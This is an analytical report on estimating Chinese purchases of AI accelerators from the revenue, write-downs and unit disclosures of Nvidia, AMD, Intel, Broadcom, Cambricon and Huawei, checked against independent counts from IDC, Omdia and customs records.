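Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the April 2025 quarter for H20s, and commitments to buy parts for them, that it no longer expected to use. Such a charge, or write-down, is an estimate of money lost on goods that customers haven't bought. An analyst who mistook it for revenue would add about 395,000 H20s to that quarter's count, almost doubling it.

The charge is also based on what the chips cost Nvidia, which is much less than their selling price. Nvidia records such charges in its cost of revenue, so they reduce profit but not revenue. Nvidia's later comparison figures imply that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue, was 60.5% in the April 2025 quarter. Without the charge, it would have been about 70.7%.

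An analyst can still divide the charge by the cost of one chip to estimate how much demand Nvidia had expected. Nvidia doesn't publish the H20's cost. If the H20 had earned the same 70.7% margin as the rest of the business, each chip would have cost about $3,300 to make, and the charge would have covered about 1.35 million chips. That is probably too many. The H20 belonged to the same Hopper generation as the H100 but sold for less than half as much, so its margin was probably lower and its cost higher.

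Another estimate, of about 920,000 H20s, comes from the $2.5 billion of sales Nvidia said it couldn't ship and the $8.0 billion it expected to lose in the next quarter. If the charge covered exactly those chips, each cost Nvidia about $4,900. Both estimates include chips that Nvidia expected to sell but had not yet built. Adding the charge to the $10.5 billion of lost sales would count many of the same chips twice, once at cost and once at the selling price.

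A charge can also be a poor guide to later sales. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments because demand had fallen. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026. A vendor that sells chips it has already written down still records the full price as revenue, so the analyst should count them in the quarter of the sale.

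### The H200 in 2026

The US government eased its H200 policy in January 2026, but in February Nvidia (2026) still assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. When it reported that quarter's results, it had not yet earned anything from licensed H200s.

The Chinese government was one reason for the delay. Nvidia said in August that its licences covered "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers, that China had restricted the sales, and that it had shipped only a fraction of what it was allowed to. Dating purchases from the American approvals would therefore place them several months too early and probably overcount them.

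Nvidia hasn't published its price for these chips. The estimate for the October quarter was 80,000 to 109,000 chips using Epoch AI's 2025 price range. The table uses a somewhat higher range of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip because the H200 has more memory than the H100 and Nvidia reported higher memory prices in 2026.

| Quarter to | Licensed H200 sales to China | Chips at $25,000 to $32,000 each |
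| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 April 2026 | none | none |
| 26 July 2026 | less than $0.89 billion | fewer than 36,000 |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 75,000 to 96,000 |

The July and October quarters together give at most $3.3 billion and about 132,000 chips. Both quarters fall entirely within 2026, so an annual estimate needs no further conversion.

Prices inside China are a poor guide to what Nvidia received. Reuters' source said sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $107,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) mentions a university that bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000. Dividing $2.4 billion by these prices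 would give only 22,000 or 38,000 chips.

The price from a year earlier is more useful because the chips were less scarce then. That price, a third of 6 million yuan, comes to about $36,000 per chip. If the other parts of the server added 38%, as in the earlier H100 example, the chip alone cost about $26,000, near the bottom of the range in the table.

Reported deliveries are another check on the revenue estimate. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Reuters reported that several large internet firms had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If all ten companies had received that many, the total would be 100,000, close to the revenue estimate. If only five had, the total would be 50,000, and many of the chips Nvidia had sold would still have been outside the mainland or with other buyers.

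On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune). The halt came a day after the US government issued new export rules, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). The chair of Nvidia's board, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

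The halt probably began before the announcement. Nvidia's forecast for the whole quarter from 26 October included no sales of licensed Hopper chips, so the company probably shipped few or no such chips in the three weeks before Kress spoke. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned shortly before the announcement but was chief executive again by the Senate hearing on 3 December. By early December, there were no reports that shipments had resumed.

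### The 15% and 25% levies

If a vendor subtracted a government levy from its revenue, dividing that revenue by the full selling price would undercount the chips sold. Neither of the levies on Nvidia's sales to China causes this problem.

In August 2025, US officials said they expected to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. That would be about $9 million, or the price of about 800 chips. However Nvidia accounted for such a payment, it would barely change the estimate.

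The levy on the H200 is a 25% import tariff. The licences require an inspection in the United States before the chips go to China, so the chips incur the tariff when they enter the United States. Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, and it includes tariffs in its cost of revenue. The $2.4 billion should therefore be the full amount customers paid. Subtracting 25% before dividing by the chip price would wrongly reduce the count from 75,000–96,000 to 56,000–72,000.

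### The chips in Hong Kong

The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $25,000 to $32,000 each, they would be worth $15.0 billion to $19.2 billion, at least four and a half times the most that Nvidia could have earned from licensed H200s by 25 October. Reuters attributed the chip count to two unnamed people and did not report who owned the chips or whether anyone had paid Nvidia for them.

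Nvidia may still have owned the 600,000 H200s, perhaps on consignment to a distributor, in which case it would have recorded no revenue from them. It had $31.6 billion of inventory at the end of July, valued at cost. If an H200 costs Nvidia a quarter of its selling price, in line with the company's 75% gross margin, 600,000 would account for $3.8 billion to $4.8 billion of that. The $0.4 billion charge would have covered only 50,000 to 64,000 chips, so Nvidia would have had to either expect to sell most of the rest or have built them after July. US export rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would need a licence to send H200s there, and 600,000 chips are hard to reconcile with licences for "small amounts".

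Another company may have bought the chips from Nvidia and sent them to Hong Kong. Nvidia would have recorded the revenue under the location of that company's headquarters and not counted it as licensed sales to China. The Taiwan line alone came to $57.3 billion over the July and October quarters, which is large enough to include such a purchase, but there is no public evidence that it did. If the chips reached Hong Kong without a licence, they would count as diverted, and the stock would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in all of 2025. Diversion is therefore unlikely to explain most of the stock.

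A late sale is even less likely. Reuters published its report on 6 November, so Nvidia would have had to sell at least $15 billion of H200s in the first twelve days of a quarter for which it forecast no such sales.

The reported number may also be wrong. Reuters' sources may have included chips that customers had ordered but Nvidia hadn't delivered, or counted the same shipment at more than one company. A stock of about 60,000, alongside 10,000 chips each for several internet firms, would easily fit Nvidia's accounts, though nothing suggests that the sources mistook 60,000 for 600,000. So far, either a much smaller stock or a large unsold inventory fits the accounts better than 600,000 completed sales. Nvidia's delayed report for the October quarter could help distinguish between these explanations if it includes another charge for H200s.

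Until it is clear who owns the 600,000 chips, an analyst should report them separately from Chinese purchases. Adding them to the 75,000 to 96,000 chips from the October quarter could count some twice, because those waiting in Hong Kong may have included some that Nvidia had already sold. An estimate of chips in mainland China should count them only after they cross the border. In July, The Information reported that the Chinese government might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, so most of a stock of 600,000 could stay outside the mainland even if Nvidia had sold every chip.

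## Applying the method to AMD, Intel and Chinese chipmakers

Regional revenue is a useful guide to accelerator purchases only when accelerators make up most of what a vendor sells in the region. That was roughly true of Nvidia in China until April 2025. It has never been true of AMD, Intel or Broadcom, which mostly sell other kinds of chips to Chinese customers and factories. Chinese chipmakers sell almost everything in China, so analysts barely need to separate their revenue by region, but other data is missing.

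| Vendor and year | Basis | China revenue | Accelerator sales to China | China revenue ÷ accelerator sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2025 | Billing | $17.1 billion | over $12 billion, by analysts' estimate | at most 1.4 |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2026 | Headquarters | $19.7 billion | $4.7 billion of H20s | 4.2 |
| AMD, 2025 | Billing | $7.8 billion | $0.4 billion to about $0.9 billion | 9 to 20 |
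| Intel, 2024 | Billing | about $15.5 billion | under $0.5 billion | over 31 |
| Cambricon, 2025 | Almost all sales are domestic | about 6.5 billion yuan | about 6.5 billion yuan | 1.0 |

### AMD

AMD still assigns revenue by billing location, the basis that Nvidia dropped in 2025. Its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $3.42 billion in 2023, $6.23 billion in 2024 and $7.75 billion in 2025, when it made up 22% of the company's total. AMD also reports $4.28 billion for Singapore in 2025, which could include purchases by Chinese firms' offices there. Adding AMD's China figure to Nvidia's current one would combine revenue assigned in two different ways. The dates are less of a problem, because AMD's fiscal year, which ended on 27 December 2025, nearly matches the calendar year.

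AMD's China revenue rose by 24% in 2025, even though the company sold almost none of its China-specific chip, the MI308, for half the year. The US government restricted the chip in April, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the restrictions had "effectively eliminated MI308 sales to China" in the second quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2025). AMD (2025) recorded no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter. Sales resumed under licence in the fourth quarter, when AMD (2026) reported about $390 million in MI308 revenue from China.

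That leaves the first quarter, before the restrictions. AMD had warned that the restrictions would cost it $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025, according to Taipei Times (2025), which averages $500 million for each of the remaining three quarters. If AMD sold MI308s at the same rate in the first quarter, its MI308 sales for the year were about $890 million.

There are no good price reports for the MI308, but it is a weakened version of the MI300X, for which Epoch AI uses a price of $10,000 to $15,000. The table applies that price range to four possible starting figures.

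| Starting figure for 2025 | Revenue | Implied chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All China revenue | $7.75 billion | 517,000 to 775,000 |
| China revenue × data-centre share of AMD's total revenue (48%) | $3.72 billion | 248,000 to 372,000 |
| MI308 sales, with $500 million assumed for the first quarter | $0.89 billion | 59,000 to 89,000 |
| MI308 sales in the fourth quarter only | $0.39 billion | 26,000 to 39,000 |

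Converting all of AMD's China revenue into accelerators would therefore give roughly nine times too many chips, or 20 times too many if first-quarter sales were negligible. Converting only the data-centre share would still give at least four times too many, because AMD's data-centre business also sells ordinary server processors. The error would be larger still with the data-centre share for the third quarter of 2026, which was 64% (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

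AMD's charges for the MI308 are as easy to misread as Nvidia's for the H20. AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026) records about $800 million of "inventory and related charges" in the second quarter of 2025, which SiliconANGLE mistakenly described as lost sales. AMD reversed about $360 million of the charge in the fourth quarter, when it began shipping the chips. An analyst who added the reversal to the $390 million of sales would count many of the same chips twice.

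A licence didn't lead to immediate sales. In August 2025, AMD's executives said the written-down stock consisted of unfinished chips. TrendForce reported that by November the company had some licences but was still assessing demand, and had left the MI308 out of its fourth-quarter forecast. AMD then sold $390 million of MI308 chips that quarter. Su said the orders dated from earlier in 2025, according to Sun (2026).

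This makes AMD's later forecasts weak evidence of how many chips it sold in 2026. The company expected about $100 million of MI308 sales in the first quarter and forecast nothing beyond that. AMD (2026) also mentioned no MI308 sales in its third-quarter outlook. But its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 had left them out too, so a missing forecast doesn't imply zero sales.

As with the H20, the 15% of licensed sales that US officials expected to receive has little effect on the estimate. Even if AMD had already subtracted it from the $390 million, customers would have paid $459 million.

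Epoch AI's method can estimate AMD's worldwide accelerator revenue but is too coarse to estimate its sales in China. AMD doesn't regularly report accelerators separately from server processors, so Epoch AI estimates the accelerator share of data-centre revenue from company statements, such as AMD's disclosure that accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Its estimate of worldwide accelerator revenue for the second quarter of 2025 is $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, and the $0.5 billion difference is larger than AMD's entire MI308 revenue in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI attributes most AMD accelerators to Meta and Microsoft, and it was unsure whether AMD had ever shipped the MI308 in large numbers.

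AMD's sales add little to the Chinese total. If an MI308 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H20, which is a rough assumption, AMD's fourth-quarter sales amount to 4,000 to 6,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 400,000 for Nvidia's official sales since 2022.

### Intel and Broadcom

Intel also assigns revenue to regions by billing location. Customers billed in China, including Hong Kong, provided about $15.5 billion of its revenue in 2024, or 29%. Most of Intel's business is processors for personal computers and servers, and China's factories assemble many of the world's laptops. A processor in a laptop bound for Germany counts as China revenue if Intel bills the manufacturer in China.

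Intel's sales of its Gaudi accelerators are tiny by comparison. The company missed its worldwide Gaudi sales target of $500 million in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even if every Gaudi had gone to China, these sales would have been about 3% of Intel's China revenue. To detect even that amount by subtraction, an analyst would have to estimate Intel's other Chinese sales to within 3%.

Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025 for about $3 billion, or $12,000 to $15,000 each. Dividing its 2024 China revenue by that price gives 1.0 million to 1.3 million accelerators. At the same price, the $500 million sales target that Intel missed equals at most 42,000 chips worldwide. Since a Gaudi 3 roughly matches an H100 on paper, the naive method would imply that China bought more than twice the computing power of all Nvidia's official sales since 2022, even though export rules kept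 Intel from selling the chip freely there. Epoch doubts that Intel met even its 2025 target, because Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025.

Broadcom reports revenue by the location it ships to. In fiscal 2024, about a fifth of its revenue, roughly $10 billion, came from deliveries to China, including Hong Kong. Many of those deliveries go to factories that put Broadcom's parts into phones, network equipment and other goods for companies elsewhere, so the figure mainly reflects where electronics companies build their products.

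Broadcom does have a large accelerator business, so its China revenue is easier to misread as evidence of accelerator sales there. It helps companies such as Google design their own AI chips and arranges the manufacturing. In fiscal 2024, AI chips and related networking brought in $12.2 billion, 65% to 70% of it from accelerators. Applying accelerators' share of Broadcom's total revenue to its China revenue would give about $1.6 billion of accelerator sales, even though its two main accelerator customers that year were Google and Meta.

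Epoch's estimate couldn't show whether Broadcom had a small Chinese customer. Epoch calculates Google's spending by subtracting Meta's spending from Broadcom's accelerator revenue, so any accelerators Broadcom made for a Chinese company in 2024 would be counted in Google's total. Only a statement from Broadcom or the customer would reveal them.

### Cambricon

Of the vendors, Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, has revenue that comes closest to measuring accelerator sales directly. More than 99% of its revenue comes from data-centre AI chips and the servers built around them, and Epoch AI assumes that nearly all of those chips are one model, the Siyuan 590. Cambricon also publishes its unit sales, which were 117,436 in 2025, but that figure includes small "edge" chips for devices outside data centres.

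Epoch removes the edge chips in four steps:

1. Cambricon said its production grew by 410% in 2025, to 127,673 units, so it must have made about 25,000 in 2024. Epoch treats these as the 590s sold that year.
2. Unit sales grew by 202% in 2025, which implies about 38,900 in 2024. Epoch assumes the other 13,900 were edge chips.
3. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip.
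4. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips, leaving 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

The first step is the weakest because it compares units made with units sold, and the production figure covers all product lines. Cambricon could have sold 590s from stock in 2024, in which case some of the 13,900 "edge chips" were accelerators. Outside evidence supports Epoch's figure, though. Independent estimates put 2024 shipments at 25,000 to 26,000. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of them, or 80%, which is close to the 79% of revenue that came from Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance.

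The 2025 estimate depends much less on this assumption. If Cambricon sold no edge chips, the count would rise by only 7%, to 117,436. If edge chips cost half as much as Epoch assumes, the count would fall to about 103,000.

Published unit totals are valuable because Cambricon's prices changed quickly. Its revenue per 590 chip rose from about 46,600 yuan (roughly $6,400) in 2024 to about 58,800 yuan (roughly $8,500) in 2025. Epoch suggests that ByteDance got a discount as the first large buyer, and that demand rose after the US government restricted the H20. Dividing 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have given 139,000 chips, 26% too many. Revenue per chip also includes the rest of any servers Cambricon sold, so it may overstate the price of the chip alone.

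Epoch counts a Siyuan 590 as 0.26 of an H100, which makes the 2025 sales about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Public figures for the chip's speed vary. One analyst report gives it a total processing performance of 4,493, equal to 0.28 of an H100, which would raise the total to about 31,000.

The method will be harder to use for 2026. Cambricon was due to start mass-producing a successor, the Siyuan 690, in the second half of the year, so one average price would cover two quite different accelerators. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 units for 2026, more than four times the previous year's sales, but this remains an ambition until Cambricon publishes its results.

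### Huawei

Huawei is by far the more important Chinese vendor, but it publishes no usable breakdown of accelerator revenue or units, so analysts estimate how many Ascend chips it produced. Epoch AI combines these estimates and puts 2024 production at about 400,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 50,000 of the newer 910C. For the 910B, the research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein each estimated 450,000 and the Chinese outlet 36kr reported 400,000, but the Financial Times reported only 200,000.

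The estimates for 2025 differ more. The last column uses the values implied by Epoch's results, about 0.35 H100-equivalents for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 556,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 392,000 |
| Bloomberg | no figure | about 300,000 | 231,000 from the 910C alone |
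| US Commerce Department | 200,000 for all Ascend chips | | 70,000 to 154,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's estimates for Huawei differ by only 15% in the number of chips but by 42% in computing power, because they assume different mixes of the 910B and the 910C, which is more than twice as fast.

Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis's work is more detailed and the other estimates are public only through press reports. That is reasonable, but Epoch's 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents seems too narrow because it excludes Bernstein's estimate.

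The Commerce Department's figure may be low because, as Epoch suggests, it covers only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Until the US government tightened its rules, Huawei relied on imported memory and on processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC. Such a count would leave out the chips Huawei built from those imports, even though Chinese buyers could still get them. Counting dies as chips can also inflate estimates, since each 910C contains two dies.

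Production also differs from purchases. In 2025, Cambricon made 10,237 more units than it sold, or 8% of its production. If Huawei also sold 8% of each year's output the following year, 64,000 chips made in 2025 would count as 2026 purchases, and 36,000 made in 2024 would count as 2025 purchases. Purchases in 2025 would then be 28,000 chips lower than production. Any chips Huawei keeps for its own cloud business are Chinese-owned but not purchased.

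Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. Small exports would make little difference to Huawei's total, but they could be large compared with a smaller vendor's sales. If Huawei exported 5% of its 2025 production, the Chinese total would fall by about 27,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Cambricon sold that year.

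## One year estimated from start to finish and checked against independent counts

Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ran from 29 January 2024 to 26 January 2025, is the easiest recent year to estimate in full. The H20 began shipping in February 2024, and Chinese firms could buy it without a licence for the rest of the fiscal year, so no ban interrupted its sales. The estimate covers only Nvidia's chips.

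### Two naive answers

The crudest method divides all of Nvidia's China revenue by about $12,200, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for an H20 in 2024.

| Basis | China revenue | Implied H20s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing location | $17.11 billion | 1.40 million |
| Headquarters location | $25.05 billion | 2.05 million |

Both answers are too high, since they turn every gaming card and network switch into an H20.

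### Starting from H20 revenue

A better estimate uses only H20 revenue. It starts from the analysts' figures that Reuters reported for 2024, about 1 million chips and $12 billion. Fortune (2025) compares the $12 billion with annual revenue of $60.9 billion, which would make H20s about 20% of Nvidia's revenue, but the $60.9 billion is from fiscal 2024, which ended before the H20 went on sale. H20s were about 9% of fiscal 2025 revenue.

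Several publications give the same numbers, but they probably share one source and should count as one piece of evidence. In July 2024, SemiAnalysis forecast sales of over a million H20s, worth more than $12 billion (TechNode, 2024). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* gives the price behind the forecast, $12,000 to $13,000 a chip. The analysts Reuters cited seven months later may have been repeating that forecast. Epoch AI also writes that estimates suggest roughly one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China in 2024.

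The $12 billion covers calendar 2024, so it leaves out 1 to 26 January 2025. If H20 sales continued in January at their average daily rate from February to December, those 26 days would add $0.93 billion. That brings the total to $12.93 billion, close to the $13.3 billion from Epoch AI's method.

The full calculation for official sales is:

| Step | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| H20 revenue, calendar 2024 | $12.00 billion |
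| Add 1 to 26 January 2025 | $0.93 billion |
| H20 revenue, fiscal 2025 | $12.93 billion |
| Divide by the average selling price | $12,200 |
| H20s sold | 1.06 million |
| Correction for intermediaries | 0 |
| Multiply by relative speed | 0.15 |
| H100-equivalents | 159,000 |

The correction for intermediaries is zero because H20 revenue already includes chips that reached Chinese firms through Taiwanese server makers or Singapore offices. There are no reports of a large H20 sale to a non-Chinese buyer that year.

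A reasonable range is 750,000 to 1.29 million chips. The upper end uses Epoch's lowest price, $10,000 per chip; its highest price, $15,000, would give 860,000. The lower end is Caijing's cautious count of 700,000 H20s for 2024, plus about 50,000 for January.

The count leaves out weaker data-centre cards. Fortune describes the H20 as the most powerful of three chips Nvidia developed for China. The other two, the L20 and L2, have no published revenue.

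### The revenue left over

H20s account for just over half of the $25.05 billion that Nvidia reported for customers headquartered in China. The rest can be divided as it was for fiscal 2026, assuming that Chinese customers bought between 25% and 50% of Nvidia's non-data-centre products.

| Part of fiscal 2025 China revenue, $ billion | Ordinary sales low | Ordinary sales high |
| --- | --- | --- |
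| H20s | 12.93 | 12.93 |
| Networking sold with the H20s | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Gaming, workstation, car and other ordinary sales | 3.83 | 7.66 |
| Unexplained | 6.65 | 2.82 |
| Total | 25.05 | 25.05 |

If Chinese firms had spent the whole $6.65 billion on H20s, the count would rise to about 1.6 million, the most the headquarters figure allows under these assumptions. For that to be true, the H20 revenue estimate would have to be too low by a third, so it is better to report this count as an outer limit than to include it in the range.

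The estimate for H100s in Chinese-owned data centres abroad is 0, with a range of 0 to 236,000. Chinese subsidiaries had needed a licence for such purchases since November 2023, so the lawful number should be close to zero. The upper bound is there because the $2.82 billion to $6.65 billion could also have paid for these chips. At $28,200 each, the middle of Epoch's range for 2024, it would have bought 100,000 to 236,000 of them.

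### Smuggled and rented chips

The central figure for smuggled chips is Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000 in 2024, or 159,000 H100-equivalents. The CNAS range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000 chips converts to 19,000 to 750,000 H100-equivalents if the mix of models matches Epoch's. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implies around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and they cover stock on only one date.

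Rented capacity is harder to assign to a year. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms could remotely access 1,026,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If remote access grew in proportion and little of it dates from before 2024, about a quarter of ChinaTalk's figure belongs to fiscal 2025, or 257,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 150,000 to 450,000. This is the weakest step in the estimate because nobody has published a count of Chinese rentals for that year.

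### An answer for each quantity

The table gives the amount added during fiscal 2025. It assumes that all the H20s went to the mainland.

| Quantity | Chips | H100-equivalents | Range, H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official sales to Chinese firms | 1.06 million | 159,000 | 113,000 to 194,000 |
| Chips in mainland China | 1.23 million | 318,000 | 170,000 to 910,000 |
| Chips Chinese firms own anywhere | 1.23 million | 318,000 | 170,000 to 960,000 |
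| Computing power Chinese firms use | no count | 575,000 | 390,000 to 1.2 million |

The combined range comes from squaring the distance from each line's central value to the end of its range, adding the squares and taking the square root. This assumes that the errors are independent. The last row does not add the offshore chips separately because ChinaTalk's remote-access figure already includes clusters that Chinese firms built abroad.

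Smuggled chips make up 14% of the chips added in the mainland but half of the computing power, because one smuggled H100 counts for nearly seven H20s. The sources of uncertainty rank as follows:

| Source of uncertainty | Low to high, H100-equivalents | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of smuggled chips | 19,000 to 750,000 | 731,000 |
| Value of an H20, from 0.15 to 0.44 of an H100 | 159,000 to 466,000 | 307,000 |
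| Rented capacity | 150,000 to 450,000 | 300,000 |
| H100s bought with unexplained revenue | 0 to 236,000 | 236,000 |
| H20 revenue and price | 113,000 to 194,000 | 81,000 |
| Adding January 2025 | 148,000 to 159,000 | 11,000 |

The 0.44 comes from the earlier example of a chip serving 100 users at once. It describes how useful an H20 is rather than how many there are, so the ranges in the previous table do not include it.

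A more accurate H20 price would therefore improve an estimate of China's computing power only slightly, but it would greatly improve an estimate of official sales, because price and revenue account for nearly all of the uncertainty there.

### Omdia's counts of buyers

The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, behind only Microsoft with 485,000 (Fortune, 2024). According to the Financial Times article carried by NZ Herald, the Chinese figures are orders and include H20s.

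heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek* pointed out that a million H20s would be far more than the number reported for these two buyers. That isn't a contradiction, because Omdia's two figures were never a total for China. If both are right, about 520,000 of the 980,000 H20s sold in calendar 2024 went to Alibaba, Baidu, the telecom operators and everyone else. Caijing's total of 700,000 would leave them 240,000.

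Omdia's counts can show that an estimate of the national total is too low, but not that it is too high. If two firms alone received 460,000, the total can't be 300,000. The counts barely help in choosing between 700,000 and a million.

Even the minimum of 460,000 is approximate. Some of the orders may have arrived in 2025, and ByteDance's total could include better chips for data centres abroad. On the other hand, Omdia may count too few chips. It estimated that Meta bought 224,000, while Meta had said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 that year. Meta never confirmed that it did. If Omdia undercounted the two Chinese firms by the same proportion, they bought almost 700,000 together, and Caijing's total for the whole country would be too low.

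Omdia's ranking is also a poor guide to computing power. If all of Tencent's chips were H20s, they had about as much computing power as 34,500 H100s, and Microsoft's had about 14 times that.

### Capital spending

A buyer's capital spending limits how many chips it can afford. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 50.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2024, up 122% from a year earlier, according to ChinaTalk, which cites Caijing. Assuming that this growth would continue, Caijing projected full-year spending of more than 130 billion yuan, or more than $18.3 billion at 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

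These companies pay for servers, so the comparison should use the price of a server. If the other parts add 38% to the cost of the accelerators, as in an H100 server, an H20 server costs about $16,800 per chip. If the other parts cost as many dollars as they do in an H100 server, the H20 server costs about $21,500 per chip. The higher price may be more realistic, since a weaker accelerator doesn't make the rest of the machine cheaper.

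The naive estimate of 2.05 million H20s fails this test. Excluding ByteDance's 230,000, which the spending figures leave out, servers for the remaining H20s would cost at least $30.6 billion. That is about 90% of the $34.1 billion total for the three internet companies' projected spending, the telecom operators' computing budgets and the known local-government projects. Little would be left for buildings or for the Huawei servers that China Mobile was buying in large numbers.

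The check is less decisive for the other estimates. Epoch AI found that Nvidia equipment reached about 30% of capital spending at Microsoft and Meta in 2024. At that share, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would have spent $5.5 billion on Nvidia equipment, enough for at most 450,000 H20s. With ByteDance's 230,000, the total is 680,000. It would reach 980,000 only if the three companies spent half of their capital budgets on Nvidia equipment or other buyers took another 300,000 chips.

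The estimate of 680,000 is close to Caijing's 700,000, but Caijing also worked partly from capital spending, so the match adds little support. Capital spending is most useful for ruling out estimates that buyers could not have afforded. It is too imprecise to reveal an error of 20% or 30% in the number of chips, because the companies don't disclose how much went on accelerators and the totals include spending abroad.

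Server sales give a tighter limit. The market research firm IDC (2025) valued China's 2024 market for accelerated servers, which have chips that speed up tasks such as AI, at $22.1 billion. Servers with graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, accounted for 69% of that, or $15.2 billion. If all of these servers had contained H20s, they would have held 710,000 to 910,000 of the chips, depending on the server price.

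That is below 980,000, but server sales come later than chip sales. If assembly takes eight weeks, about 160,000 of the H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024 would have reached customers in 2025, leaving about 820,000 in servers sold in 2024. The two figures then agree, though any other chips in those servers would lower the number of H20s implied by IDC's value. IDC's value doesn't support an estimate well above a million, and it fits the lower half of the range slightly better.

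### Customs records

Customs data could in principle show chips arriving in China regardless of who paid Nvidia. But trade categories cover whole servers and record their value, so the analyst still has to assume a price and a mix of models.

The most useful comparison is between Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to roughly 100,000 chips. Epoch estimates that 449,000 chips were smuggled in those two years, so this route could account for a little under a quarter of them.

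A gap like this can reveal trade that only one country recorded, but not chips that neither recorded. It doesn't prove smuggling either, because importers usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where they believe the goods are going. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. The $3.2 billion also covers two years, so it can't replace the smuggling line for fiscal 2025.

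Customs records are more useful for a rough check on the national total. In Epoch's newer database, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which combines these records with domestic production, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. Ten per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 million. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside the country come to 1.8 million with smuggling and 1.4 million without. The customs result fits better with substantial smuggling than with none, although the database runs into 2026 and "about 10%" could be off by 100,000 chips or more.

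### IDC's count for 2025

One independent count differs sharply from what vendor revenue implies. *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes As Domestic Chipmakers Enjoy Bigger Share* (Pan and Chen, 2026) reports IDC data showing that vendors shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, AMD 160,000 and Chinese vendors 1.65 million.

Nvidia sold about $5.6 billion of H20s to China in calendar 2025. At $11,400 each, that is 492,000 chips, 1.7 million fewer than IDC's figure of 2.2 million cards. If all 2.2 million had been H20s, they would have cost $25 billion, more than Nvidia's entire China revenue for the year.

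IDC's figures for Chinese vendors help to narrow down the cause, because they agree well with other evidence.

| Vendor, 2025 | IDC | Other evidence | IDC ÷ other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 800,000 (Epoch AI) | 1.0 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 117,436 units sold, including edge chips | 1.0 |
| AMD | 160,000 | 59,000 to 89,000 MI308s, from revenue | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 492,000 H20s, from revenue | 4.5 |

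IDC's data match closely for Huawei and Cambricon, so they can't be very unreliable in general. The problem is specific to the two American vendors, which both also sell many cheaper graphics cards.

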